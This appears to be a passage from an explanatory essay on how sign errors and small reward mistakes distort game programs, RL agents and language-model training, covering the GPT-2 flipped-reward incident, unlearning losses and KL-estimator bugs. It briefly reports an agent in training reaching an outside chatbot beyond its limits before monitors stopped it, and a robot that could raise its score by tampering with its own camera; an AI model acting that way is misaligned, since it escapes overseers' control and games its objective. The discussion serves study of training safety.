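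The exact numbers matter much less than the signs. In the general model in *Temporal changes in stimulus perception improve bio-inspired source seeking* (2019), the loving vehicle's wheel speeds can be any decreasing function of the light on the same side. The numbers matter more in Braitenberg's next design, where the wires speed a wheel up as the light grows but slow it down beyond some brightness, so the effective sign of the connection depends on the distance to the lamp. Such a vehicle may approach, turn away when the light becomes too strong, circle back and repeat this indefinitely, without any change to its wiring.

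Braitenberg used words like "coward" as a deliberate provocation. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, built such vehicles in a video-game engine and stresses how much of their behaviour comes from the placement of the sensors and from the surroundings, which a description such as "it is afraid of light" leaves out. Braitenberg also points out that working out a vehicle's wiring from its behaviour is harder than building the vehicle, a point Shalizi singles out in his review of the book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*. Even the simple designs can move in many ways. A recent book co-written by the cognitive scientist Jeff Yoshimi takes 250 pages to work out their spirals, meanders and other paths, according to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior*.

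### A minus sign in a game tree

A vehicle reacts to the current light, while a game program looks ahead. The standard method for two-player games is minimax. The program scores the positions it might reach, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program, and picks the move with the best result under that assumption.

Suppose the program can play move A or move B. After A the opponent has two replies, worth 3 and 9 points to the program. After B the replies are worth 5 and 6. A programmer can handle both players with a single rule:

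```
side = +1 at the program's turn, −1 at the opponent's turn
choose the move with the largest side × score
```

The minus sign makes the program assume that its opponent will choose the lowest score, so it values A at 3 and B at 5, and plays B. The table compares this program with two faulty versions, each facing an opponent who actually chooses the lowest score.

| Program | Value of A | Value of B | Move | Points obtained |
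|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 5 | B | 5 |
| Minus sign missing at the opponent's turn | 9 | 6 | A | 3 |
| Every final score negated | −9 | −6 | B | 5 |

Without the minus sign, the program treats its opponent as a partner. It plays A because it predicts 9 points, but gets 3. The error is in its prediction of the other player's move. Its objective is correct, and so is its choice among the values it has computed.

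When a programmer negates every final score, the program's objective becomes losing, but it still plays the correct move in this position. With its scores reversed, it predicts that the opponent will choose a reply worth 9 after A and 6 after B. It minimises the score, so it chooses B. A test on this position would pass the program with the completely reversed objective and fail the one with the correct objective.

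This result is less unusual than it looks. With two moves, two replies to each and four different scores, the correct program always avoids the move that could lead to the lowest score. The program with the missing minus sign chooses the move that could lead to the highest score, and the program with negated scores avoids that move. The program with negated scores therefore chooses correctly only when the highest and lowest scores follow the same move, as they do here, and the program with the missing minus sign only when they follow different moves. When the scores are placed at random, they follow the same move one time in three. A test set needs positions of both kinds to catch both errors.

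An even simpler test for negated scores is a position where the program can win in one move. The program with negated scores doesn't make the winning move, but the one with the missing minus sign does, because the game ends before the opponent can reply.

Many game programs score each position from the viewpoint of the player about to move, then flip the sign at every step back through the search tree. If the scoring function always uses the program's own viewpoint by mistake, the effect depends on how many moves ahead the program looks. After an even number of moves it is the program's turn again and the scores are correct, but after an odd number it is the opponent's turn and every final score has the wrong sign. The same code can therefore play well when it looks four moves ahead and play to lose when it looks five moves ahead.

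### Whether such programs have an objective

An observer might say that one of Braitenberg's vehicles is trying to reach the lamp, but the vehicle contains only wires, with no scores that a programmer could negate as in the game program. Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) is about this difference. It describes an imaginary robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to eliminate blue objects.

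Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot shoots at the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. He next gives it human-level intelligence in a separate module and teaches it how projectors work. It still shoots at the hologram, because the module isn't connected to the firing rule. If someone fits the robot with a lens that makes yellow look blue, it shoots yellow objects and does nothing to remove the lens. Alexander concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The robot's builders had a goal in mind but programmed only the firing rule.

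In a reply to the essay, Wei Dai suggested a different robot that behaves the same way. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and has a utility function that counts blue cells as bad. This robot does have an objective in its code, but the world isn't a grid of coloured cells, so it is unclear what the objective refers to outside the robot's model. Another commenter pointed out that the robot might do equally well by altering its camera to see less blue. This would increase the robot's utility if the function scores the predicted camera image, but not if it scores the objects that the model places in the world, provided the model distinguishes a changed object from a changed camera.

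Alexander is right about his own robot, at least if an objective has to be a rule in the code that scores outcomes or actions. By that definition the vehicles have no objective, and Hitomi's thruster matrix had none either. The autopilot comes closer to having one. Its rule is the one a designer would get by working out which way to turn to reduce the squared error, and the version with the wrong sign increases the squared error at every step. But the running program never computes the squared error, so it contains no score that anyone could correct.

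The hologram can be used to test for this distinction. Suppose a programmer improves the predictions of Wei Dai's robot, so that its model includes projectors and what happens when a laser hits one. The robot would start shooting the projector, even with no change to its objective. Better predictions would make no difference to Alexander's robot, because its firing rule doesn't use predictions.

A sign error also changes an agent's behaviour more if the agent chooses actions by predicting and scoring their results. If a programmer reverses the comparison in Alexander's robot, it fires at everything that isn't blue. This could do a lot of damage, but the robot still only moves forward, sweeps its camera and fires. If the programmer reverses the utility function in Wei Dai's robot, it looks for the action it predicts will leave the most blue cells. If it has only a laser, that may mean leaving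 blue objects alone. If it also had a paint sprayer and a model of what paint does, it would start painting things blue, even though painting isn't specified as a goal in its code.

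## Sign errors in learning agents

A learning agent has one more place for a sign error than a programmed agent: the update rule. A programmer can reverse the whole reward, one term of it, or the update, and the results differ. Jueng's classroom tool is simple enough to show this by hand. With a goal worth 10 points, its update for the final step is

Q ← Q + 0.3 × (10 − Q)

The table follows this estimate from a start of 0.

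| Sign error | After 1 success | After 2 | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.1 | 6.57 | 9.99 |
| Reward reversed | −3 | −5.1 | −6.57 | −9.99 |
| Update reversed | −3 | −6.9 | −11.97 | −1,890 |
| Both reversed | 3 | 6.9 | 11.97 | 1,890 |

If the reward is reversed, the agent accurately learns that the goal is worth −10 and stays away from it. Reversing the update instead makes each success push the estimate further from the correct value, and the gap grows by 30% each time. The two faults look identical after a single success. An agent with a reversed update and several available actions may also keep switching between them, seemingly at random.

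When the reward and the update both have the wrong sign, the errors cancel only in part. The update term becomes −(−10 − Q) = 10 + Q instead of 10 − Q, so the reward is correct but Q still has the wrong sign. The agent heads for the goal, so a test of its behaviour would not reveal the error, but its estimate is already 189 times too high after 20 successes.

Language-model training computes the gradient, the rate at which the objective changes with each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that raises the objective. Reversing this update has the same effect as reversing the sign of the whole objective, so the two errors cancel exactly if both are made. However, the usual objective has two terms, and a sign error may affect only one of them.

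### The GPT-2 incident

The best-known case happened at OpenAI in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Labellers picked the best of four possible continuations, and these choices trained a reward model. The objective had the usual form:

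reward − β × KL

The KL penalty was meant to keep the text readable. When training worked as intended, 5,000 comparisons were enough to produce a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

During the project, someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it had to continue. Ziegler and colleagues found this remarkable because a flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text, but this output was fluent and "maximally bad".

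Flipping the signs of both terms in the objective should reward the model for drifting away from readable English, so the account is puzzling at first. Checking the four possible combinations of signs shows what probably happened.

### Four combinations of signs

Suppose a passage has only five possible continuations, and β is 1.

| Continuation | Probability under the starting model | Reward |
|---|---|---|
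| Cheerful sentence | 20% | 3 |
| Neutral sentence | 79% | 0 |
| Sexually explicit sentence | 1% | −6 |
| Cheerful gibberish | One in a billion | 5 |
| Gloomy gibberish | One in a billion | −5 |

With the correct signs, the best policy again makes each continuation's probability proportional to p₀ × exp(R/β). Flipping only the reward's sign changes this to p₀ × exp(−R/β). The starting model's probabilities, p₀, still enter the formula in the same way, so gibberish stays rare, but the lowest-scoring continuations gain the most probability.

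Reversing the KL term has a different effect because it rewards drift. A policy that always gives the same answer has a KL of log(1/p₀), which is larger for rarer answers. Mixing several answers never scores higher than giving the best single one, so the best policy always gives the answer with the highest R + β log(1/p₀), or −R + β log(1/p₀) if the reward is reversed too. In the example, log(1/p₀) is about 21 for either kind of gibberish and 1.6 for the cheerful sentence.

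| Objective | Best policy |
|---|---|
| reward − KL (correct) | Cheerful 84%, neutral 16% |
| −reward − KL (reward reversed) | Explicit 83%, neutral 16% |
| reward + KL (KL term reversed) | Always cheerful gibberish |
| −reward + KL (both reversed) | Always gloomy gibberish |

The bonus would be far larger in practice. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, or pieces of text, and its continuations in this task were 24 tokens long, so at least one continuation must have a log(1/p₀) of 260 or more. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for one of their summarisation tasks. At that value, the bonus for that continuation would be at least 26 points. They scaled the reward model so that its scores on the starting model's text had a standard deviation of 1.

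In the book task, the training program also adjusted β automatically, raising it by up to 2% per adjustment whenever the model had drifted beyond a target. If only the KL term's sign were reversed, drifting past the target would increase the bonus for drifting further, causing the same runaway as in the autopilot with the wrong sign.

Removing the penalty is enough to ruin the text. Ziegler and colleagues removed it in a test where an automatic classifier of product reviews supplied the reward. The model gave the same string of words, including "flowed instantly easily easily easily", for every passage they show. The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive.

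The incident fits the second row of the table, where only the reward is reversed. The puzzle arises because "reward" has two meanings in the paper. It can mean the reward model's score alone, or the score with the KL penalty already subtracted. A bug that negated the combined quantity would reverse both terms, and this explains the remark that flipping the reward usually produces incoherent text. If the bug also flipped the penalty inside that quantity, the result would be

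−(reward + β × KL) = −reward − β × KL

The penalty's sign changed twice and ended up correct, while the reward model's score changed sign once. Writer, who co-wrote a later video script about the incident under that pseudonym, similarly suggests that someone may have deleted one minus sign from code that the program used in two places. This is conjecture, since OpenAI never published the exact details, but it accounts for everything in the paper's description.

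The paper also contains a sign error. Its formula for the reward model's loss, which training minimises, lacks a minus sign. Code that followed the printed formula would teach the reward model to give its lowest scores to the continuations people had chosen, and a language model trained on those scores would again write fluent text that people dislike. If another bug then negated the scores, the two errors would cancel out. The good results show that the actual code had the correct sign.

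### Why the text was sexually explicit

The minus sign made the model write the text with the lowest scores, and the labelling instructions largely determined what that text was. The researchers asked labellers to choose the most positive and happy continuation, and to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The reward model learned to score such text very low. Because exp(−R/β) is largest where R is lowest, the model favoured the explicit text that the researchers had meant to keep out. Without the rule against offensive text, the lowest scores might have gone to grim or hostile stories instead.

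The instructions don't fully explain the result, because they covered other offensive text as well. The starting model probably determined which kind appeared. Among continuations with equally low scores, the formula gives the highest probability to those with the highest p₀, which are the ones GPT-2 was already most likely to write.

More human feedback would not have corrected the model. If labellers kept rejecting explicit text and the reward model kept learning from their choices, its scores for that text would fall further, and the reversed sign would turn those lower scores into larger rewards.

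In 2022, researchers at a drug-design company reversed part of their software's objective to find out how easily someone could misuse the software. It normally penalised molecules for predicted toxicity, but when the researchers rewarded toxicity instead, it proposed highly toxic compounds. As with GPT-2, the part of the system that made its output realistic still worked, so the reversal made a useful tool dangerous. Some people fear a reversed objective in a much more capable agent for the same reason.

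### Noticing the error and stopping the run

The researchers were asleep while GPT-2 trained and found the problem only after the run had finished. Even if they had been awake, they might not have noticed it from a graph of the reward. If the program recorded the reward after the faulty sign change, the graph would have risen just as it does in a successful run.

The labellers were in a better position to notice. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the same work, reports a typical delay of about 30 minutes between generating a sample and receiving its label. The researchers suggested letting any labeller halt a training run that had gone wrong, much as Toyota workers can pull an Andon cord to stop the production line. This could well have worked here, since anyone who read a few samples would have seen that they were not happy stories. It would help less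 if the reversed term affected each answer only slightly, or if the reward were reversed only some of the time.

OpenAI has since built faster ways to stop a job. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out its safeguards from training to public release. One is a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. It also stops output if the system itself fails. Because it acts in the infrastructure that runs the models, it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

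The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. In September 2026, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞. A quick halt would have shortened that last delay. In 2019, the delay occurred because no one was both aware of the problem and able to act on it, which the proposed stop cord would have addressed.

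### A loss with no floor

Most training programs minimise a loss, and many losses have a lowest possible value. A language model learns to predict text by reducing −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct next token. This loss can't go below 0, which it reaches when p is 1. As the loss approaches 0, the updates shrink and training stabilises.

Negating the loss turns its lower bound into an upper bound. The program now minimises log p, which falls without limit as p approaches 0, and the updates don't shrink as it falls. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the correct one probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is its only adjustable number. With a step size of 1, each correct update adds 1 − p to z, and each reversed update subtracts 1 − p. Correct updates therefore shrink towards 0 as p approaches 1, while reversed updates grow towards 1 as p approaches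 0. Starting from z = 0, where p = 0.5, a hundred correct updates bring z to about 4.6 and p to about 99%. A hundred reversed updates bring z to about −98.6 and p to about 10⁻⁴³.

Developers sometimes reverse the sign of the loss deliberately. A company may want a model to forget private or copyrighted text without the expense of training a new one. Gradient-ascent unlearning raises the model's prediction loss on that text to try to undo the original training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested this on TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. The model's performance on everything else soon fell to zero, and it began to write gibberish. All the model's abilities depend on the same weights, so continually lowering the probability of one set of answers damages the rest.

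Even the forgetting improved only briefly before getting worse again. The aim was a model that behaves as if it had never seen the biographies. Such a model would still answer questions in ordinary sentences. Gradient ascent brought the model close to this behaviour, but further training moved it away again.

Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), puts the floor back. With p₀ as the probability of the unwanted answer before unlearning, its loss is

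(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here β is a setting unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The loss can't fall below 0, because the quantity inside the logarithm can't fall below 1. The updates also shrink as p becomes small compared with p₀. In the example with two answers and β = 1, a hundred NPO updates take z to about −5.9 and p to 0.3%. After 10,000 updates, z would be about −10.6, compared with roughly −10,000 under gradient ascent.

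The 1 inside the logarithm causes all of this. If a programmer leaves it out, the expression simplifies to 2 log(p/p₀), which gives gradient ascent at twice the speed. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO's updates also become those of gradient ascent in the limit as β approaches zero.

On TOFU, it was difficult with earlier methods to make a model forget 10% of the data without ruining the model. Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results at 50% by combining NPO with ordinary training on the text the model was supposed to keep. The ordinary training matters because NPO specifies only which answers the model should stop giving, not which ones it should give instead.

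Later work still treats NPO as a standard method. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the lower bound on the loss, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilised form of gradient ascent. As the second title suggests, this kind of forgetting may be incomplete. The loss measures how likely the model is to give a particular answer to a particular prompt, and a low probability doesn't prove that the information is gone from the weights.

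### A penalty with the right value and the wrong gradient

A KL penalty can have the correct sign, weight and value and still fail to restrain the model. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports this fault in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode of GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models.

The exact KL penalty is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too long to compute. Programs therefore sample an answer y from the model and compute log(p(y)/p₀(y)), where p is the model's current probability for that answer. Averaged over many samples, this log ratio equals the KL, so the value in the training log is correct. The trouble starts when the program differentiates the log ratio to find out how to change the weights. The starting model doesn't change, so p₀ drops out and only the gradient of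 log p(y), written ∇log p(y), remains. Its average over the model's own answers is

Σ p(y) × ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇log p(y) is ∇p(y) divided by p(y). The last holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. On average, then, the penalty has no effect on training. It only adds noise, which increases with β.

The gradient of the full sum shows what went missing:

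∇KL = Σ ∇p(y) × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + Σ p(y) × ∇log p(y)

The first sum describes how a change in the weights makes some answers more common and others less common. The second sum equals zero. The software that computes gradients treats the sampled answer as fixed, so it omits the first sum and keeps only the second.

GRPO uses a different estimate, which adds p₀(y)/p(y) − 1 to the log ratio. The added term averages zero and makes the estimate less noisy. A third estimate is half the square of the log ratio. To compare the three, suppose training has raised the earlier model's share of flattering answers from 10% to 50%. The gradients below are with respect to a single number z that controls this share, as in the unlearning example. A positive gradient means the penalty pushes the share back down.

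| Estimate | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | 0.511 | 0.549 |
| Log ratio | 0.511 | 0 |
| GRPO's estimate | 0.511 | 0.400 |
| Half the squared log ratio | 0.734 | 0.549 |

Of the three estimates, only the one with the wrong value has the right gradient, so an engineer who checked only the values would reject it.

Tang and Munos show that GRPO's estimate follows the gradient of a different penalty, the KL with the two models swapped. This still pulls the model towards its starting point, but the model settles in a different place. With flattery's earlier one-point advantage and β at 1, flattery's share settles at 32% instead of 23%. With the plain log ratio, nothing keeps the model near its starting point, and the share heads towards 100%.

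The restraint in GRPO comes entirely from the term added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying this term by any number scales the restraint by the same factor but doesn't change the estimate's average value. A minus sign in front of the term would therefore make the penalty push the model away from its starting point, at −0.400 in the example, while the average value in the log stayed at 0.511.

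One remedy is to subtract β times the log ratio from the reward without differentiating this penalty. Training multiplies each reward by ∇log p(y), so the penalty's average contribution becomes the missing first sum. This works for the log ratio but fails for GRPO's estimate. Suppose the flattering answer has become too rare, at 1% instead of 10%. Its log ratio is −2.3, so subtracting it gives the answer a bonus of 2.3 points (with β = 1) and makes it more common again. GRPO's estimate for the same answer is +6.7, so subtracting it penalises the answer and makes it rarer still, even though no line of the code contains a wrong sign.

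*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared these versions by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Where the program puts it | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | In the reward | Correct | Stable |
| Log ratio | Differentiated in the loss | Wrong | Unstable |
| GRPO's estimate | In the reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
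| GRPO's estimate | Differentiated in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

The collapse is expected, since the penalty makes rare answers rarer. The instability of the differentiated log ratio is harder to interpret. One model was unstable at every value of β tested except 0.1, while the other had trouble at 0.1 and 1. This irregular pattern is consistent with added noise, which destabilises some runs but not others. The last row shows that a wrong gradient doesn't always ruin training, although the correct gradient produced better models, both on mathematics and on other subjects.

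*What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that nearly every implementation of GRPO still has this fault, and recommends putting the log ratio in the reward until the software libraries change. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes keeping the value of GRPO's estimate but using the gradient of the squared estimate. That gradient is correct only if the samples come from the current version of the model, but many training systems save time by reusing answers from a slightly older version.

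A test on a tiny model can catch these errors before an expensive run. If the model has only two possible answers, a programmer can work out the exact KL gradient by hand and compare it with the average gradient from the training code. In the example above, the faulty code's gradient would average 0, while the correct value is 0.549.

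## Small numerical changes that switch the best policy

An objective can have all the right signs and still contain a slightly wrong number. Lowering the taxi's crash penalty from 41 to 39 moved every trip to the fast road, not just a few, because the program always picks the road with the highest score.

When an agent makes only one decision, a programmer can predict such a switch by comparing two scores. In a task with many steps, changing one number in the objective can change the best move at several points, each at a different value of that number.

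### Russell and Norvig's grid world

The standard example comes from Russell and Norvig's chapter *Making Complex Decisions*. A robot moves around a grid with four columns and three rows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | Exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | Wall | | Exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | Start | | | |

Entering an exit ends the run and gives the reward shown. Each step spent on any other square gives a step reward, normally −0.04. Rewards are not discounted, so a robot that reaches the good exit after ten steps gets a total of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

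The robot moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If it hits a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. The obvious list of moves (up, up, right, right, right) reaches the good exit only about 33% of the time, so the robot needs a policy that gives a move for every square it might end up in.

The best policy depends on the step reward. In the table, (3, 2) means column 3, row 2. The table leaves out three squares, where the robot heads for the good exit unless the step reward is positive.

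| Step reward | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | → | → | → | ↑ | → | → |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | ↑ | → | ↑ | ← | ↑ | → |
| −0.04 | ↑ | ← | ← | ← | ↑ | → |
| −0.0221 to 0 | ↑ | ← | ← | ↓ | ← | → |
| Above 0 | Any | Any | Any | ↓ | ← | ← |

In the first row, the penalty for each step is so large that the robot heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one. In the second, it takes the shortest route to the good exit, despite the risk of slipping into the bad one. At −0.04, it reduces that risk by going the long way round from (3, 1).

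When the step reward is between −0.0221 and 0, each step loses so little reward that the robot takes no risks. In (4, 1), just below the bad exit, it pushes against the bottom edge until a slip carries it left, which takes ten attempts on average. When the step reward is above 0, the robot avoids both exits forever. A change of just over 0.04 has turned an agent that looks for the exit into one that never leaves, for the same reason that adding a constant changed the best policy in other tasks that can end.

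Two of the published boundaries are slightly off. Solving the grid's equations exactly gives −1.6497 instead of −1.6284 and −0.4526 instead of −0.4278. Gao also sends the robot up from (3, 2) in the case with the most negative step rewards, reasoning that the good exit is better on average. But at a step reward of −2, going up returns −3.90 and walking into the bad exit returns −3.57, so the bad exit is better.

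A time limit can have a similar effect. With three steps left, a robot in (3, 1) has to go up to have any chance of reaching the good exit. With 100 steps left, it has time to go left instead.

### Why the score bends and the choice jumps

A hint in *Exercise 17.7*, a textbook problem about this grid, explains the switches: the value of any fixed policy changes linearly with the step reward, r. Changing r does not affect a fixed policy's chance of reaching each exit or its average number of steps. Its expected return is the average exit reward plus r times the average number of steps.

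Take a robot in (3, 2) that follows the −0.04 policy everywhere else.

| Move in (3, 2) | Chance of ending in the bad exit | Average steps | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 12% | 2.3 | 0.753 + 2.33r |
| Left | 0% | 11.3 | 1 + 11.34r |

These two lines cross at r = −0.0274. At r = −0.028, going up returns 0.688 and going left returns 0.682. At r = −0.027, going up returns 0.691 and going left returns 0.694. The best return rises slightly, from 0.688 to 0.694, but the robot switches from walking past the bad exit to pushing against a wall, and its average run becomes almost five times as long.

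Each additional policy adds a line. The best policy is the one whose line is highest, and the height of that line is the best return. Where the highest two lines cross, the best policy switches abruptly, while the best return changes slope without jumping.

The best policy also changes at a step reward of about −0.0448, much closer to the usual −0.04. At that value, the best move in (3, 1) switches from left to up, so a programmer who typed −0.045 instead of −0.04 would change the policy. This mistake would not harm a robot starting in the bottom left corner, because it never enters (3, 1) under either policy. A robot that started in (3, 1) would lose about 0.02 points.

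### How large an error is safe

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If every action value is off by less than half the gap, the best action doesn't change. For example, if the best action is worth 10 and the second best 9, errors below 0.5 leave the best action's score above 9.5 and every other action's score below 9.5.

Hahsler's *MDP* lists the value of every action in the grid at a step reward of −0.04. The smallest gap between the best and second-best actions is in (4, 1), where going left is worth 0.428 and going down 0.410. Errors below about 0.009 in the action values therefore leave the whole policy unchanged.

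Larger errors may also be harmless, since the half-gap rule allows for the worst case, in which the best action loses value and the runner-up gains it. Changing the step reward moves both values in the same direction. In (3, 1), changing it from −0.04 to −0.0448 lowers the value of going left by 0.041 and of going up by 0.022. The gap between the two values was 0.019, so both drops are more than half the gap, but they only bring the two actions to a tie. Russell and Norvig give a more extreme case with γ = 0.9. A standard algorithm that repeatedly improves its estimates of the squares' values finds the best policy after four rounds, when one estimate is still wrong by 0.46.

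The second result limits the damage when the policy does change. Suppose every coded reward is within ε of the intended one. Over an endless run, any policy's coded return then differs from its intended return by at most

d = ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let V be the highest possible intended return. The policy that achieves it has a coded return of at least V − d. The agent follows the policy with the highest coded return, so its coded return is also at least V − d. Its intended return is at most d below its coded return, so it is at least V − 2d. The value loss is therefore at most 2d, or 2ε/(1 − γ).

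With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2 points. An agent can lose nearly that much. Suppose it chooses between two endless tasks that should give 0.519 and 0.500 points per step, but the code gives 0.509 and 0.510. The agent then chooses the worse task and loses 0.019 points per step, or 1.9 in total after discounting.

Whether 2 points is a lot depends on the task. If good behaviour earns close to 1 point a step, the best return is close to 100 and the agent loses at most about 2% of it. In the grid world, 2 points is the whole difference between the good exit and the bad one, so the bound puts almost no limit on how badly the agent can do.

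The bound gives no guarantee when γ = 1, because the sum ε + ε + ε + … grows without limit. If a programmer enters a step reward of +0.01 instead of −0.04, the robot never leaves. By the intended measure it loses 0.04 points at every step, or 40 points after 1,000 steps, and the loss keeps growing. Discounting keeps the loss finite. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 100 times the step reward, so the robot still prefers the good exit until the step reward passes 0.01. Even if it then stays forever, its intended return is −4. A strict time limit of N steps also works, and the same proof gives a maximum loss of 2εN without discounting.

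### The Policy Cliff

Xu applies this kind of reasoning to language models in *The Policy Cliff*. Action values change continuously with the rewards, but the policy can jump when several actions are tied for best, because a tiny change in the rewards can remove some of them from the tie. A small enough change can't make a clearly worse action best, so where one action is strictly best, the choice stays the same, as the half-gap rule also implies.

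The proof of the jump runs backwards. It starts from two tied actions and raises the value of one by a small amount δ. It then works out which rewards would produce these new values:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the best action in the next situation)

The resulting rewards differ from the original ones by at most (1 + γ)δ. An arbitrarily small change can therefore make the chosen action the only best one. A policy that had split its choices evenly among ten tied actions would move 90% of its probability to that action all at once.

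Exact ties arise constantly when language models are trained with a verifier. A verifier that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one scores all correct answers equally, whether they are short or long, careful or sloppy. Any small extra term in the reward then determines which correct answers score highest. Xu cites an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck, who subtracted 0.0003 points for each token by which an answer missed a requested length. Their models learned to keep to the length and were no less accurate than a model under a hard token limit. The example is less extreme than the coefficient suggests, because an answer that missed by 1,000 tokens lost 0.3 points.

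### Removing the jumps with an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. With a bonus of weight α, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q now includes future bonuses. This probability changes continuously with the rewards. The table shows how often the taxi would take the fast road if the slow road scored 5.

| Weight of the bonus, α | Fast road scores 4 | Fast road scores 4.9 | Fast road scores 5.1 |
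|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | 52% |

With α = 1, the step from 4.9 to 5.1 hardly affects the taxi's behaviour, but the taxi now takes the fast road on 27% of trips even when that road is one point worse. With a smaller bonus, the taxi takes the worse road less often, but its behaviour changes more sharply around the switch point.

Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, the share of probability that moves in any situation is at most

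ε / (2α(1 − γ))

This removes the jumps but may still allow large changes in long tasks. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 could move half the probability. For errors above 0.02, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

### How far the experiments support the theory

Xu also reports a direct test on a language model with 72 billion parameters that can process images. Three reward models guided its training, one each for safety, human values and general prompts. The first two training runs differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. A third run used the first run's reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. The three resulting models performed very differently on tests of safety and human values that were unlike their training data.

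This is weak evidence for the theory. The paper doesn't report the size of the "slight" modification, so readers can't compare the change in reward with the change in behaviour. It also reports no repeat runs. Two runs with identical rewards can produce different models because training samples its data and answers at random, a variation the paper mentions. The third run didn't change the reward models, so it is more relevant to sensitivity to training data.

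Even a reliable difference between two runs wouldn't show that the best policy jumped, because a steep but continuous change would look the same. These runs also included a KL penalty, and with an exact KL penalty the best policy changes continuously, much as it does with an entropy bonus. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001, so a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000. In practice, a change that steep may not differ much from a jump.

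A better experiment would change the reward by several known amounts and repeat each run a few times. The paper's other evidence comes from reinterpreting published experiments in which the reward change was large or of unknown size, and Xu concedes that the theory has not been systematically validated by experiment. The theorems show that tiny reward changes can switch the best policy of an idealised agent, but how often this happens to trained language models is still unknown.

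### Small on average is not small everywhere

The value-loss bound holds only if every reward is nearly right. Developers usually measure the average error on a set of test examples, which is a weaker check. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of 1,000 possible answers perfectly, but scores the last one +10 when it is a harmful answer worth −10. Its average error is only 0.02. If no other answer scores as high as 10, an agent trained on this reward model gives the harmful answer every time.

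An average test error of 0.02 understates the risk because the agent gives answers in different proportions from those in the test. The harmful answer was a thousandth of the test data but is the only answer the agent produces. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *STARC* that test accuracy holds only for the distribution of the test data, and that optimising the reward necessarily changes the distribution.

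A small average error does limit the loss if this shift is limited. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes the shift with a constant K, which caps how many times more often any particular move occurs in the agent's behaviour than in the test data. In the example, K is 1,000, and multiplying it by the average error of 0.02 gives the full error of 20. If the agent's answers had resembled the test data, K would have been close to 1 and the average error would have been a fair guide to the loss.

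### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Training an agent on a reward function and watching what it does is an unreliable way to check the function. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Comparing the two reward functions would have revealed the difference beforehand.

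The Euclidean distance between two reward functions, the square root of the sum of their squared differences, is a poor measure of how differently they make an agent behave. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant can produce a large distance without changing the best policy, while reversing the sign of every reward produces only a small distance if the rewards are all close to zero.

The distance proposed by Gleave and colleagues, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes the effect of potential-based shaping. It replaces each reward with

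R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

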